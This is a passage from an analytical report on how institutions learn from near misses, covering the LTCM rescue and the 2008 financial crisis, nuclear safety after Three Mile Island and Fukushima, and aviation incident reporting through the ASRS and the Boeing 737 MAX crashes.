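Hyman Minsky's theory that stability is destabilising explains how reasonable people could behave this way. After years without a crisis, lenders see few defaults and conclude that lending is safer than they had thought. Minsky described three kinds of borrower. Some can repay both the interest and the loan from their income. Others can pay only the interest and must keep refinancing. The riskiest cannot pay even the interest and depend on their assets rising in price. During a long calm, more borrowers fall into the riskier groups, until a modest shock can cause widespread defaults.

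Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the theory on 60 countries and 259 banking crises, with data going back to 1800 for the oldest markets. For each country and year, they measured volatility, meaning how much share prices moved from month to month. Because normal volatility differs between countries and periods, they compared each country's volatility with its long-run trend, estimated using only past data. They checked whether unusually high or low volatility over the previous years predicted the start of a banking crisis.

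The level of volatility did not predict crises once factors such as inflation and government debt were accounted for, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. The effect was greatest when volatility was averaged over five years. A 1% fall below its trend then raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%, compared with 0.64% over one year. The intermediate steps that Minsky's theory requires also followed calm periods: unusually high lending, in data for 37 countries since the 1960s, and unusually high leverage, in data for 31 countries since the 1980s.

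Low volatility alone scored 76% at separating the years when crises started from other years, on a scale where a coin toss scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. That makes it a useful warning sign, but relying on it would still produce many false alarms.

Danielsson and colleagues did not find the relationship before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less. They also did not find it in a sample of 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, using either of two lists of crises. They think this sample had too few crises to reveal a pattern. They may be right, but the sample covers the period most like the run-up to 2008.

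Their study is better evidence for Minsky than for the false-confidence argument, because it measures how calm markets were, not how well crises were managed. Markets can be calm because nothing has gone wrong or because someone handled the last problem well. The result applies to 1998 only if the rescue helped restore calm, which is plausible but which they did not test. They also found that a country was less likely to have a banking crisis if it had already had one in the previous five years, possibly because a full-scale crisis makes people more careful for a few years. LTCM's near-collapse was not a banking crisis, and it may have cost too little to make people as careful.

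### Would a tougher response to LTCM have prevented 2008?

Some causes of the 2008 crisis had little to do with LTCM. In *The Crisis*, Greenspan (2010) says he thinks the end of the Cold War led long-term interest rates to fall worldwide, which then led to house-price bubbles in more than a dozen countries. He says the crisis itself came from American mortgages to risky borrowers, and that firms packaged these mortgages into securities on a large scale from 2003 to 2006. Greenspan had his own record to defend, but the FCIC, which blamed him by name, also concluded that the housing collapse set off the crisis. Hedge fund disclosure rules would not have stopped bad mortgages, but the Fed could have used its existing powers to set stricter standards for mortgage lending.

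The LTCM crisis also gave little warning about the dangers of overnight borrowing, because the fund had been more careful about this than many of its lenders. According to Lee, most of its loans were for longer periods. Bear Stearns and Lehman relied on loans that lenders could refuse to renew the next morning, and both collapsed in 2008 when lenders pulled out.

Mortgage losses would have done less damage if the firms that held the mortgages had borrowed less. The fall in technology shares from 2000 destroyed trillions of dollars of wealth without bringing down a large American bank, largely because investors had not bought most of the shares with borrowed money. Greenspan conceded that firms held too little capital and cash to stop the panic from spreading. Stricter capital rules for investment banks after 1998 would probably not have prevented the housing bust, but they could have limited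 the damage to a deep recession instead of a financial collapse. The CFR post similarly concludes that the real failure was leaving heavily indebted firms unrestrained once markets had calmed down.

### Asia's reserves and the Fed in March 2020

Some institutions clearly did prepare. In 1997, investors pulled their money out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and several of their neighbours. These countries' central banks ran short of the dollars needed to defend their currencies and pay foreign debts. Afterwards, the region's governments built up large reserves of foreign currency. South Korea had less than $10 billion in usable reserves at the end of 1997 and more than $260 billion in early 2008. In 1998, Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% and South Korea's by about 5%. In 2009, Indonesia's economy grew by more than 4% and South Korea's grew slightly.

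The reserves were only part of what protected Asia in 2008. The crisis began in the United States, Asian banks owned few of the bad mortgage securities, and China's spending programme helped its neighbours. South Korea's reserves were not enough on their own. Its currency fell sharply, and in October 2008 the Fed agreed to lend its central bank up to $30 billion. Ben Bernanke, later the Fed's chairman, argued in 2005 that money from countries such as these was holding down American interest rates. If he was right, the reserves Asia built to protect itself may have helped inflate the American housing bubble.

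Experience also helped the Fed respond to COVID-19. In March 2020, investors rushed to sell almost everything for cash. Within days the Fed revived several emergency programmes from 2008, including loans to bond dealers, purchases of companies' short-term debt and support for money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. In the earlier crisis, the Fed had started the loans to dealers seven months after the trouble began, and the purchases of short-term debt after fourteen months. Markets recovered within weeks and no large American bank failed, although banks also had more capital than in 2008 and Congress was spending heavily.

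The revival probably did strengthen the expectation of rescue. On 23 March the Fed went further than in 2008 by promising to buy companies' longer-term bonds. Companies' borrowing costs fell quickly, although the Fed bought nothing under this programme until May, so investors were responding to the promise alone. Money market funds needed rescuing for a second time, despite two rounds of reform since 2008. But reckless lenders do not cause pandemics, and a 2010 law had already stopped the Fed from designing emergency loans for a single failing company. Investors may reasonably expect help in a general panic without expecting it for their own bad bets. It is harder to tell how much extra borrowing the expectation of rescue has encouraged.

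The crises in Asia in 1997 and the United States in 2008 were catastrophes. They show that institutions can prepare after a disaster, but they provide much less evidence about whether the smaller crises of the 1990s could have prompted the same preparation.

### The five tests

LTCM was a good but incomplete warning of the causes of the 2008 crisis. Lee lists seven problems from 1998 that returned in 2008, including heavy borrowing, poor risk models and the danger of mass sales of collateral. The list leaves out mortgage lending. Lee chose the seven knowing what happened in 2008, but the Working Group had described most of them in 1999, so the list is not just hindsight.

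The weaknesses that earlier crises exposed were poorly corrected. Regulators wrote guidance, but in 2008 and 2009 an international group of bank supervisors found serious risk management failures at many of the largest firms.

The result on exposure is worse, because three of the big investment banks had at least tripled in size. In the simple model of incidents and catastrophes, strong learning cuts the risk by 72%, but tripling the exposure would leave the risk only about 16% lower than at the start, and actual learning was much weaker than the model assumes.

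Lenders' caution faded much faster than the Fed's practical knowledge of how to run a rescue. Lenders became stricter with hedge funds in late 1998 but had begun to relax again by April 1999, when the President's Working Group remarked that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". The Fed still had its knowledge of rescues in March 2020. Caution is harder to maintain because stopping lenders from making profitable loans is unpopular in good times, whereas hardly anyone objects to keeping the plans for an emergency programme on file.

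The LTCM rescue was also hard to repeat on a larger scale. It worked because fourteen healthy firms could afford to save one failing firm. In November 1999 Congress removed most of the remaining barriers between commercial banks and securities firms, and the two became more alike. As a result, the FCIC argues, the financial system had lost the backup that Greenspan called a spare tyre by the time of the crisis. In September 2008 the New York Fed again called in the heads of the big banks, this time to save Lehman, but many of the banks were short of capital themselves. Lehman also had too many creditors, and too little time, for a deal like LTCM's. The Treasury eventually bought $260 billion of shares in banks, according to FCIC staff, about seventy times what the fourteen firms had put into LTCM.

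## Nuclear power: what changed after Three Mile Island and what did not

The American nuclear industry and its regulator, the NRC, changed a great deal after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, whereas American financial regulators changed little after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management. No American reactor has melted down since the accident. The industry had ignored a nearly identical incident earlier, so one can compare how it behaved before and after a shock.

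### The warning from Davis-Besse

The incident happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. In these reactors, pumps drive water past the hot fuel under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure, and its relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. If this valve sticks open, cooling water escapes until someone closes a second valve, called the block valve.

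The relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open on 24 September 1977. As the pressure fell, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill, so they shut off the emergency pumps. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed the block valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

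Engineers in three organisations saw the danger. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake again. In February, Bert Dunn of Babcock & Wilcox wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered and damaged the fuel, and asked the company to send operators clearer instructions. Colleagues in another department feared that his instructions would lead operators to overfill the system. They asked a third department to decide, but it never did. In April, Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis and waited nine months for a reply.

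None of these warnings reached the operators of Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that Dunn's warning could have prevented it. According to the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, but the company had not told its customers.

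Several engineers picked out the 1977 incident more than a year before the accident and correctly explained why it mattered, but the industry failed to act on it. Anyone looking for precursors at the time would have had a lot of reports to sift through. American plants filed about 19,400 event reports between 1969 and 1979, and analysts later counted 169 of the events, or roughly one in 115, as precursors, according to the National Academy of Engineering.

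Three Mile Island's owners might have failed to act on a warning even if they had received one. The Kemeny Commission found that analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants, that the reports then took months to reach the right people, and that operators got one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere. Staff had also mishandled an incident of their own. After the plant's relief valve stuck open in 1978, they installed a control-room light that showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

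### The accident

Early on 28 March 1979, trouble with water-purifying equipment that had been failing repeatedly for 18 months probably set off the accident. The steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, lost their normal water supply. Pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, although the light suggested that it had closed. The emergency pumps started, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, much as operators at Davis-Besse had done.

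This time the reactor had been running near full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The Kemeny Commission found that the fuel would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. It cited an estimate that a few tons of fuel at most had turned liquid. Engineers who got cameras into the reactor years later found that about half the core had melted.

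The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, which are rare, and paid much less attention to small leaks. Yet a major risk study in 1975 had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as harmful. On that study's figures, the Kemeny Commission wrote, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run. (One reactor running for one year is one reactor-year.)

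The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980. His team thought the industry's main weaknesses lay more in management than in equipment, and criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to learn from operating experience. In 1974 a relief valve had stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, as one later did at Three Mile Island, and the Beznau operators spotted it within minutes. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, adds that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant.

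### What the industry and the regulator built

In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its inspection teams visit each plant and include experienced staff from other companies. INPO also accredits training and helps struggling plants. Its analysts study an incident at one plant and write recommendations for all the others, and later inspection teams check whether each plant has followed them. Under this system, a warning like Dunn's would reach the other plants.

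INPO grades each plant but keeps its findings private. Insurers take the grades into account when they set premiums. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The article also reports that the chairman of one power company said he always knew how his nuclear plant was doing but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

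Competitors do not normally police each other this closely. Part of the explanation is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. Since 1975, if an accident's damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country must help pay the rest. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry acted so fast after the accident. But money can only be part of the reason, because in 1979 each owner risked at most $5 million per reactor, and claims from Three Mile Island never got high enough to trigger the payments. Owners had more to fear from the public and the government, who might have closed every plant after a second accident. The limit has since risen to roughly $160 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the country's 95 reactors.

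Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner bluntly that its management was to blame, and the company's top two executives left within months. Joseph Rees argues in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that INPO's private pressure depends on the NRC's power to close plants.

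Operators' training and instructions changed too. Three Mile Island's operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the accident they later faced. The NRC eventually required each plant to have a simulator that matched its own control room, so crews now practise accidents that they will probably never see. The old emergency procedures required operators to work out what had gone wrong before they could choose the right instructions. The new ones tell them how to use temperature, pressure and water level to keep the fuel covered and cool, even if they do not know the cause. This matters because Perrow argued that operators of complex systems often cannot work out the cause in time.

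The NRC set up an office to study operating data and hired Michelson, whose warning had gone unheeded, to run it. It also started its precursor programme, which draws on the reports that plants must file by law. To estimate the risk from an event, staff multiply the chances of the further failures that would have led to core damage. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply, its backup pumps fail once in 1,000 attempts, and operators fail to restart them one time in ten. The event then had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in core damage. NRC inspectors work at every plant, so an owner would find it hard to hide an incident.

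INPO and the NRC also share information. INPO collects data on equipment failures, which the NRC uses in its risk models (Coyne, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*, 2024). INPO's staff look for worsening trends in everything from single components to whole plants. They write up a large enough gap as an "area for improvement" (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

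Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry learned little from routine incidents, even those nearly identical to the accident. It learned far more from them afterwards, because the accident had made it pay for inspectors, analysts and simulators.

### The operating record

By most measures American reactors then ran much better.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
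| Unplanned automatic shutdowns of a typical reactor, per year | About 7 (1980) | Fewer than 1 (since about 2000) |
| Electricity generated, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% (1980) | About 90% (since the early 2000s) |
| Precursors with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage | 17 (1984) | 2 (2015–2024, all ten years) |
| Estimated chance of severe core damage, per reactor-year | 2.3 in 1,000 (1969–1979) | 1.6 in 10,000 (1980–1981) |

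The NRC also counts what it calls significant events, such as serious failures of safety equipment. Its chairman, Dale Klein, said in 2007 that the average number per reactor had dropped to nearly zero over 20 years. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 74 precursors of all sizes between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

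The estimates of core-damage risk need the most care. They suggest that the risk fell by more than 90% almost at once, but Three Mile Island accounts for much of the first figure. One meltdown in slightly more than 400 reactor-years is a rate of more than 2 per 1,000 reactor-years. Almost any period that begins just after a rare disaster will look safer than the period that includes it. The analysts have also changed their models and selection rules many times, and the National Academy of Engineering warns against using the reports to judge the overall trend in risk.

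The absence of meltdowns since 1979 provides a rough check. American reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years since the accident. At the estimated pre-1979 rate of 2.3 meltdowns per 1,000 reactor-years, about ten meltdowns would be expected on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 30,000. So the risk has fallen, unless the true rate before 1979 was much lower than the estimate. If it was 1 in 2,000, the chance of no meltdowns since then would be about 10% even without any reforms. The record also doesn't establish how low the risk is now, because a fleet with a risk of 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have about an even chance of the same record.

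It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reforms. All American nuclear companies joined INPO, so there is no comparison group here either. Many reactors were still young in 1980, and new plants have more problems at first, which probably explains some of the early shutdowns. Age explains the precursors less well, since in the first study they did not vary with a plant's age.

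Changes in ownership came too late to explain most of the fall in shutdowns. By 1990 a typical reactor had only one or two a year, and most plant sales and mergers came from the late 1990s onwards. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), credit the sales and mergers with raising plants' output by about 10%. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures. The effect of better equipment is harder to separate from that of the reforms. Modern controls for the water supply removed a common cause of shutdowns, but INPO was also pressing owners to reduce shutdowns, and some new equipment was a response to the accident.

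Plant owners also had a financial motive. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Jeff Place of INPO puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. The article also cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The timing fits this claim. The reforms probably explain much of why American plants ran more smoothly in the 1980s, but it is much less certain that the risk of a catastrophe fell as much.

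### The hole in the reactor's lid

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor lid when the nozzle moved. Beside it they found a hole about the size of an American football. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure.

A burst lid would have drained cooling water from the reactor, and two other faults could have made the leak harder to handle. Debris might have clogged the drain through which the plant would recycle the water, and the emergency pumps had a design flaw. NRC staff estimated that all the faults together had added 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage, according to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (2005). *Unacceptable Risk* (2012), by anti-nuclear campaigners at the Public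 Interest Network, calls the incident perhaps the most dangerous in America since Three Mile Island. By the NRC's figures, one event was worse. In 1985 the same plant, Davis-Besse, lost all water to its steam generators, which had about a 1 in 100 chance of ending in core damage.

Staff had seen signs of the corrosion for years. Rust particles clogged air filters so quickly that workers sometimes had to change them every other day instead of every month. A photograph from 2000 shows reddish deposits running down the lid. Managers treated these as separate nuisances. They also had warnings from other plants. After a nozzle leaked at Bugey in France in 1991, the French power company began replacing its reactors' lids. Inspectors found dangerous cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina in early 2001, and the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's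 owner wanted more time, and NRC staff, who had drafted an order to shut the plant down, let it run until February 2002.

The system built after Three Mile Island failed seriously at Davis-Besse. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had found the corrosion, and the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer. GAO concluded in a 2004 report that the NRC should have identified or prevented the problem. Because the NRC misjudged Davis-Besse, good ratings today deserve some caution. The NRC put only five of the 95 American reactors in the second-best of its five categories for 2025, according to Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*.

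The system still worked in part. Workers were examining the nozzles because of the cracks at Oconee, so a precursor at one plant helped them find a worse problem at another before anyone was hurt. In 1978 the same kind of warning had led to no action. It was partly luck that the remaining steel held until workers found the hole.

### Fukushima and the warnings about floods

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Its emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The water knocked out most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down over the next few days, and more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

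An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament and led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "manmade" in its July 2012 report. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They learned this from a study partly prompted by a 2004 flood at an Indian nuclear plant. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 15.7 metres. Executives asked for more research instead of building defences, and the company gave the regulator this figure only four days before the disaster.

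Belief in safety made the problem harder to fix. The companies and regulators had told the public that the plants were already safe, and the commission found they feared that admitting the need for more protection would lead to lawsuits and shutdowns. In the early 1990s, when the regulators looked at long power cuts, they asked the companies for reasons not to prepare for one. Such warnings are easy to find afterwards, and Japanese courts have disagreed over whether TEPCO's executives could have foreseen the tsunami. But TEPCO could have protected its generators and switchgear from water, or put spares on higher ground, without being sure of the forecast.

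Before 2011, Japanese reactors had some of the lowest rates of unplanned shutdown in the world. Those rates measured how well staff ran the plants on ordinary days, not whether seawater could flood the generators. Across the world's nuclear industry, typical losses became smaller after 1979, but the tail of extreme losses became heavier.

The same tsunami hit the Tokai Daini plant farther south. In response to a new forecast by the local government in 2007, the plant's owner had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. The pumps cool the plant's three emergency generators, two of which kept working. The third failed because workers had not finished sealing part of the new defences. This is unusually good evidence that acting on a warning can prevent a disaster, though the waves at Tokai were much lower than those at Fukushima.

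On 27 December 1999, a storm pushed water over the dykes at France's Blayais nuclear plant, on an estuary near Bordeaux, and into the basements of two reactors. The water disabled several safety pumps and part of the cooling supply, but the plant still had enough equipment to cool the reactors. The owner, Électricité de France, already knew the dykes were too low but had postponed raising them. After the flood, it raised them, sealed vulnerable rooms and reviewed the danger of flooding at every French nuclear plant.

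The French clearly learned more from Blayais than TEPCO did from its studies. It may have helped that water had entered a French plant, while TEPCO's executives had only a calculation. But no flood as extreme as Fukushima's has tested the French defences, and reviewing flooding carefully had not prepared the plants for every danger. After 2011, France's regulator ordered extra generators and protected equipment for disasters beyond what the plants' designers had assumed, and Électricité de France created a national rapid-response team.

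An earthquake in 2007 damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant and made the emergency office there hard to use. To prepare for another earthquake, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima, which opened in 2010, and stationed fire engines at the plant. Some of these preparations were also useful when the plant flooded in 2011. Staff ran the response from the new centre and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. This did not stop the meltdowns, but the response would have been much harder without the earlier preparations.

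### The five tests

The stuck valves before 1979 had nearly the same causes as the Three Mile Island accident. Since then, a few unusual faults have accounted for most of the estimated risk. Reyes reports that 7 of 163 precursors made up 74% of the estimated risk from precursors in American plants between 1993 and 2004. Four of the seven were flaws that had existed since the plants were built. Hunter found the same pattern in 2015–2024, when 2 of 74 precursors made up about 65%. These estimates are incomplete because the models in 2005 did not fully cover fires or floods, and by 2024 only 23 of the NRC's 67 plant models included fire, according to Coyne.

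The American industry improved most at correcting problems. A warning like Dunn's would now go to every plant, and inspectors would later check what the plants had done about it. However, Hunter found that the precursors with the most serious inspection findings most often involved poor procedures or a plant's failure to fix known problems. Emergency diesel generators also caused 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the worst three-year total since the programme began.

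Exposure grew less than in finance. The country has fewer reactors than in 1990, but owners run them far more of the time, have raised the output of many and plan to keep some running for 80 years. Going from 56% to 90% of maximum output means each reactor generates about 1.6 times as much electricity. If risk rose in proportion, a 72% cut in risk from good learning would shrink to about 55%. That probably overstates the increase in risk, since the plants run more because they break down less.

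The industry has kept up its inspections and training for more than four decades, much longer than lenders stayed cautious after 1998, partly because unplanned shutdowns are expensive and the habits that prevent them pay for themselves. Flood defences such as higher sea walls don't bring the same savings, which may be why both TEPCO and Électricité de France put off spending on them.

The ability to handle a larger accident remains the least tested part of the industry's preparations. Three Mile Island damaged one reactor, while Fukushima's staff had to manage several at once after an earthquake wrecked roads and power lines. American companies have since bought portable pumps and generators and keep more in two national depots, near Memphis and Phoenix. Evacuating people could be harder than supplying equipment. Detailed evacuation plans for American plants cover a radius of about 10 miles,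 but in March 2011 the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from Fukushima.

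## Aviation: incident reporting and the accidents it did and did not prevent

The American nuclear industry began sharing warnings systematically after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. American aviation had started three years earlier, also after a disaster that followed a similar near miss.

### The mountain near Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, west of Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was more than 40 miles away. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, although that minimum applied only to a later part of the approach. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

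Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. United had recently invited its crews to report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots did. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), United's other pilots and the FAA learned of the danger, but the industry had no accepted way to warn everyone quickly.

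Poor communication was only part of the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. It also found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after an approach clearance. The FAA could have clarified those responsibilities without a new reporting system.

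### How a report becomes a warning

The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975 and agreed in August that NASA should run it. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents copy its design.

The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so few would want to report their own mistakes to it. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and promises leniency to people who report, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, sets the policy and handles the reports.

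A pilot who descends too early because of a confusing chart can report it on a form that has her name and phone number on a separate strip. Experienced analysts, many of them former pilots or controllers, read the report within a few days and may phone her for details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it to her, and remove anything else from the report that might identify her. If the chart looks dangerous, they alert whoever can correct it. NASA also puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and publishes lessons from them in a monthly bulletin.

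The stamped strip can protect the pilot from penalties. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, it will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as the mistake was unintentional, she reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found her breaking its rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

In its first 20 years, ASRS processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing anyone's identity. It issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. Airline pilots sent 71% of the 2,568 reports that arrived in March 1996. Controllers sent 83, and cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and others sent only 33 in total. ASRS therefore collected far more information about cockpit mistakes than about maintenance mistakes. It also cannot measure how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people made it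 without reporting it.

NASA has no doubt that its Aviation Safety Reporting System has saved lives, and it probably has, but the system's alerts can only inform people of a hazard. Pilots trust NASA because it has no power over them, but that lack of power also means it cannot make an airport repaint a sign or the FAA move a route.

### Flight recorders and the joint safety team

Pilots can report only what they notice. Since the 1990s, American airlines have also examined data from ordinary flights, as some European airlines had done for decades. Software searches recordings of speed, height and other measurements for flights that, say, approached a runway too fast. In a typical programme, managers see the trends, but only a trusted pilot, often from the union, can find out who was flying and talk to them privately. Fifty fast approaches to one runway in a month suggest that something is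 wrong with the approach, since that many crews are unlikely to be careless in the same place.

In the late 1990s, government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80% in ten years. Its members include the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions. They studied past crashes, listed measures that might have prevented them and chose the ones they expected to reduce risk the most for the money. Airlines adopted most of the chosen measures voluntarily. The team later added data from incident reports and flight recorders, which the FAA and the airlines have pooled since 2007.

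The team itself estimated that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From March 2009 until January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

### Fifty years of falling risk

Flying has become much safer worldwide too. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a passenger's chance of dying per commercial flight boarded, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

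| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal. They killed 394 people on board, about twice the average yearly death toll for 2021–2025, and two crashes caused more than three-quarters of the deaths. If the true average is six fatal accidents a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year in four, so 2025 is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous.

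Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Deaths per flight have changed less in recent years. IATA's averages work out to about 5.7 deaths per million flights for 2021–2025 and 5.6 for 2016–2025.

Incident reporting is only one possible reason for the long fall in aviation accidents. Engines fail far less often than they did in the 1970s. Radar and satellite navigation help pilots know where they are, and automatic systems warn them when they are about to hit the ground or another aircraft. Crews practise emergencies in simulators, and airlines now train junior pilots to challenge a captain who is making a mistake.

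The crash of TWA 514 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Werfelman (2024) writes that the crash prompted calls for both terrain warning systems and confidential reporting. The FAA ordered airlines to fit an early version of the warning system the month of the crash, and ASRS opened 16 months later. Crashes into mountains then became rarer, as one would expect if either the warnings or the reporting worked.

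The risk roughly halved from each decade to the next, with no obvious change of pace after ASRS began in 1976, so the timing does not suggest that ASRS in particular caused the decline. The largest fall, by a factor of almost three, came between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. The joint safety team's work may have contributed to that fall, but airlines were also installing much better terrain warnings at the time. Engineers and regulators introduced many of these improvements in response to something that had gone wrong, usually a crash rather than an incident.

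Differences between countries suggest that institutions affect air safety. Airlines everywhere can buy the same Boeings and Airbuses, yet in 2018–2022 passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Older aircraft and worse airports probably explain some of that gap.

Countries that investigate accidents more diligently are not consistently safer. IATA found that African countries completed only 19% of the accident reports they owed for 2019–2023, and Africa has the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81%, the most of any region, and had more than ten times the accident rate of North Asia, which completed 67%. A regression study of airlines' near misses comes closer to a real test because it compares airlines with one another.

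### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta. Mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air had just replaced a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when this angle became too steep. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so the false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The captain, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, eventually switched off the motor that MCAS was using and flew on to Jakarta.

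The crew now knew almost everything that the next crew would need. But in his notes for the mechanics, the captain mentioned only faulty readings and a warning light. He left out the stall warning, which had shaken his control column for most of the flight, and the switches the crew had used to save the aircraft. The mechanics cleaned some parts and cleared the plane to fly. The next morning a different crew had the same fault, did not use the switches and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the incomplete notes among the causes.

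The Lion Air crash was itself a warning about every other MAX. Within ten days, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault. In December, its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after one of its sensors failed, killing 157 people. The crew had used the switches to turn off the tail motor, but they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand and turned the motor back on. Regulators then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States.

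ASRS was badly placed to prevent either crash because the fault lay in Boeing's design and the FAA's approval of it, neither of which pilots see. In November 2018, at least two American pilots told ASRS that a MAX had unexpectedly dipped its nose after take-off. But both had switched on the autopilot, and MCAS did not operate with the autopilot on. They had probably met a different problem, so following up their reports would probably not have uncovered the dangerous fault in MCAS.

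### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, which runs along the Potomac River and passes under the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet there, but the collision happened at about 278 feet.

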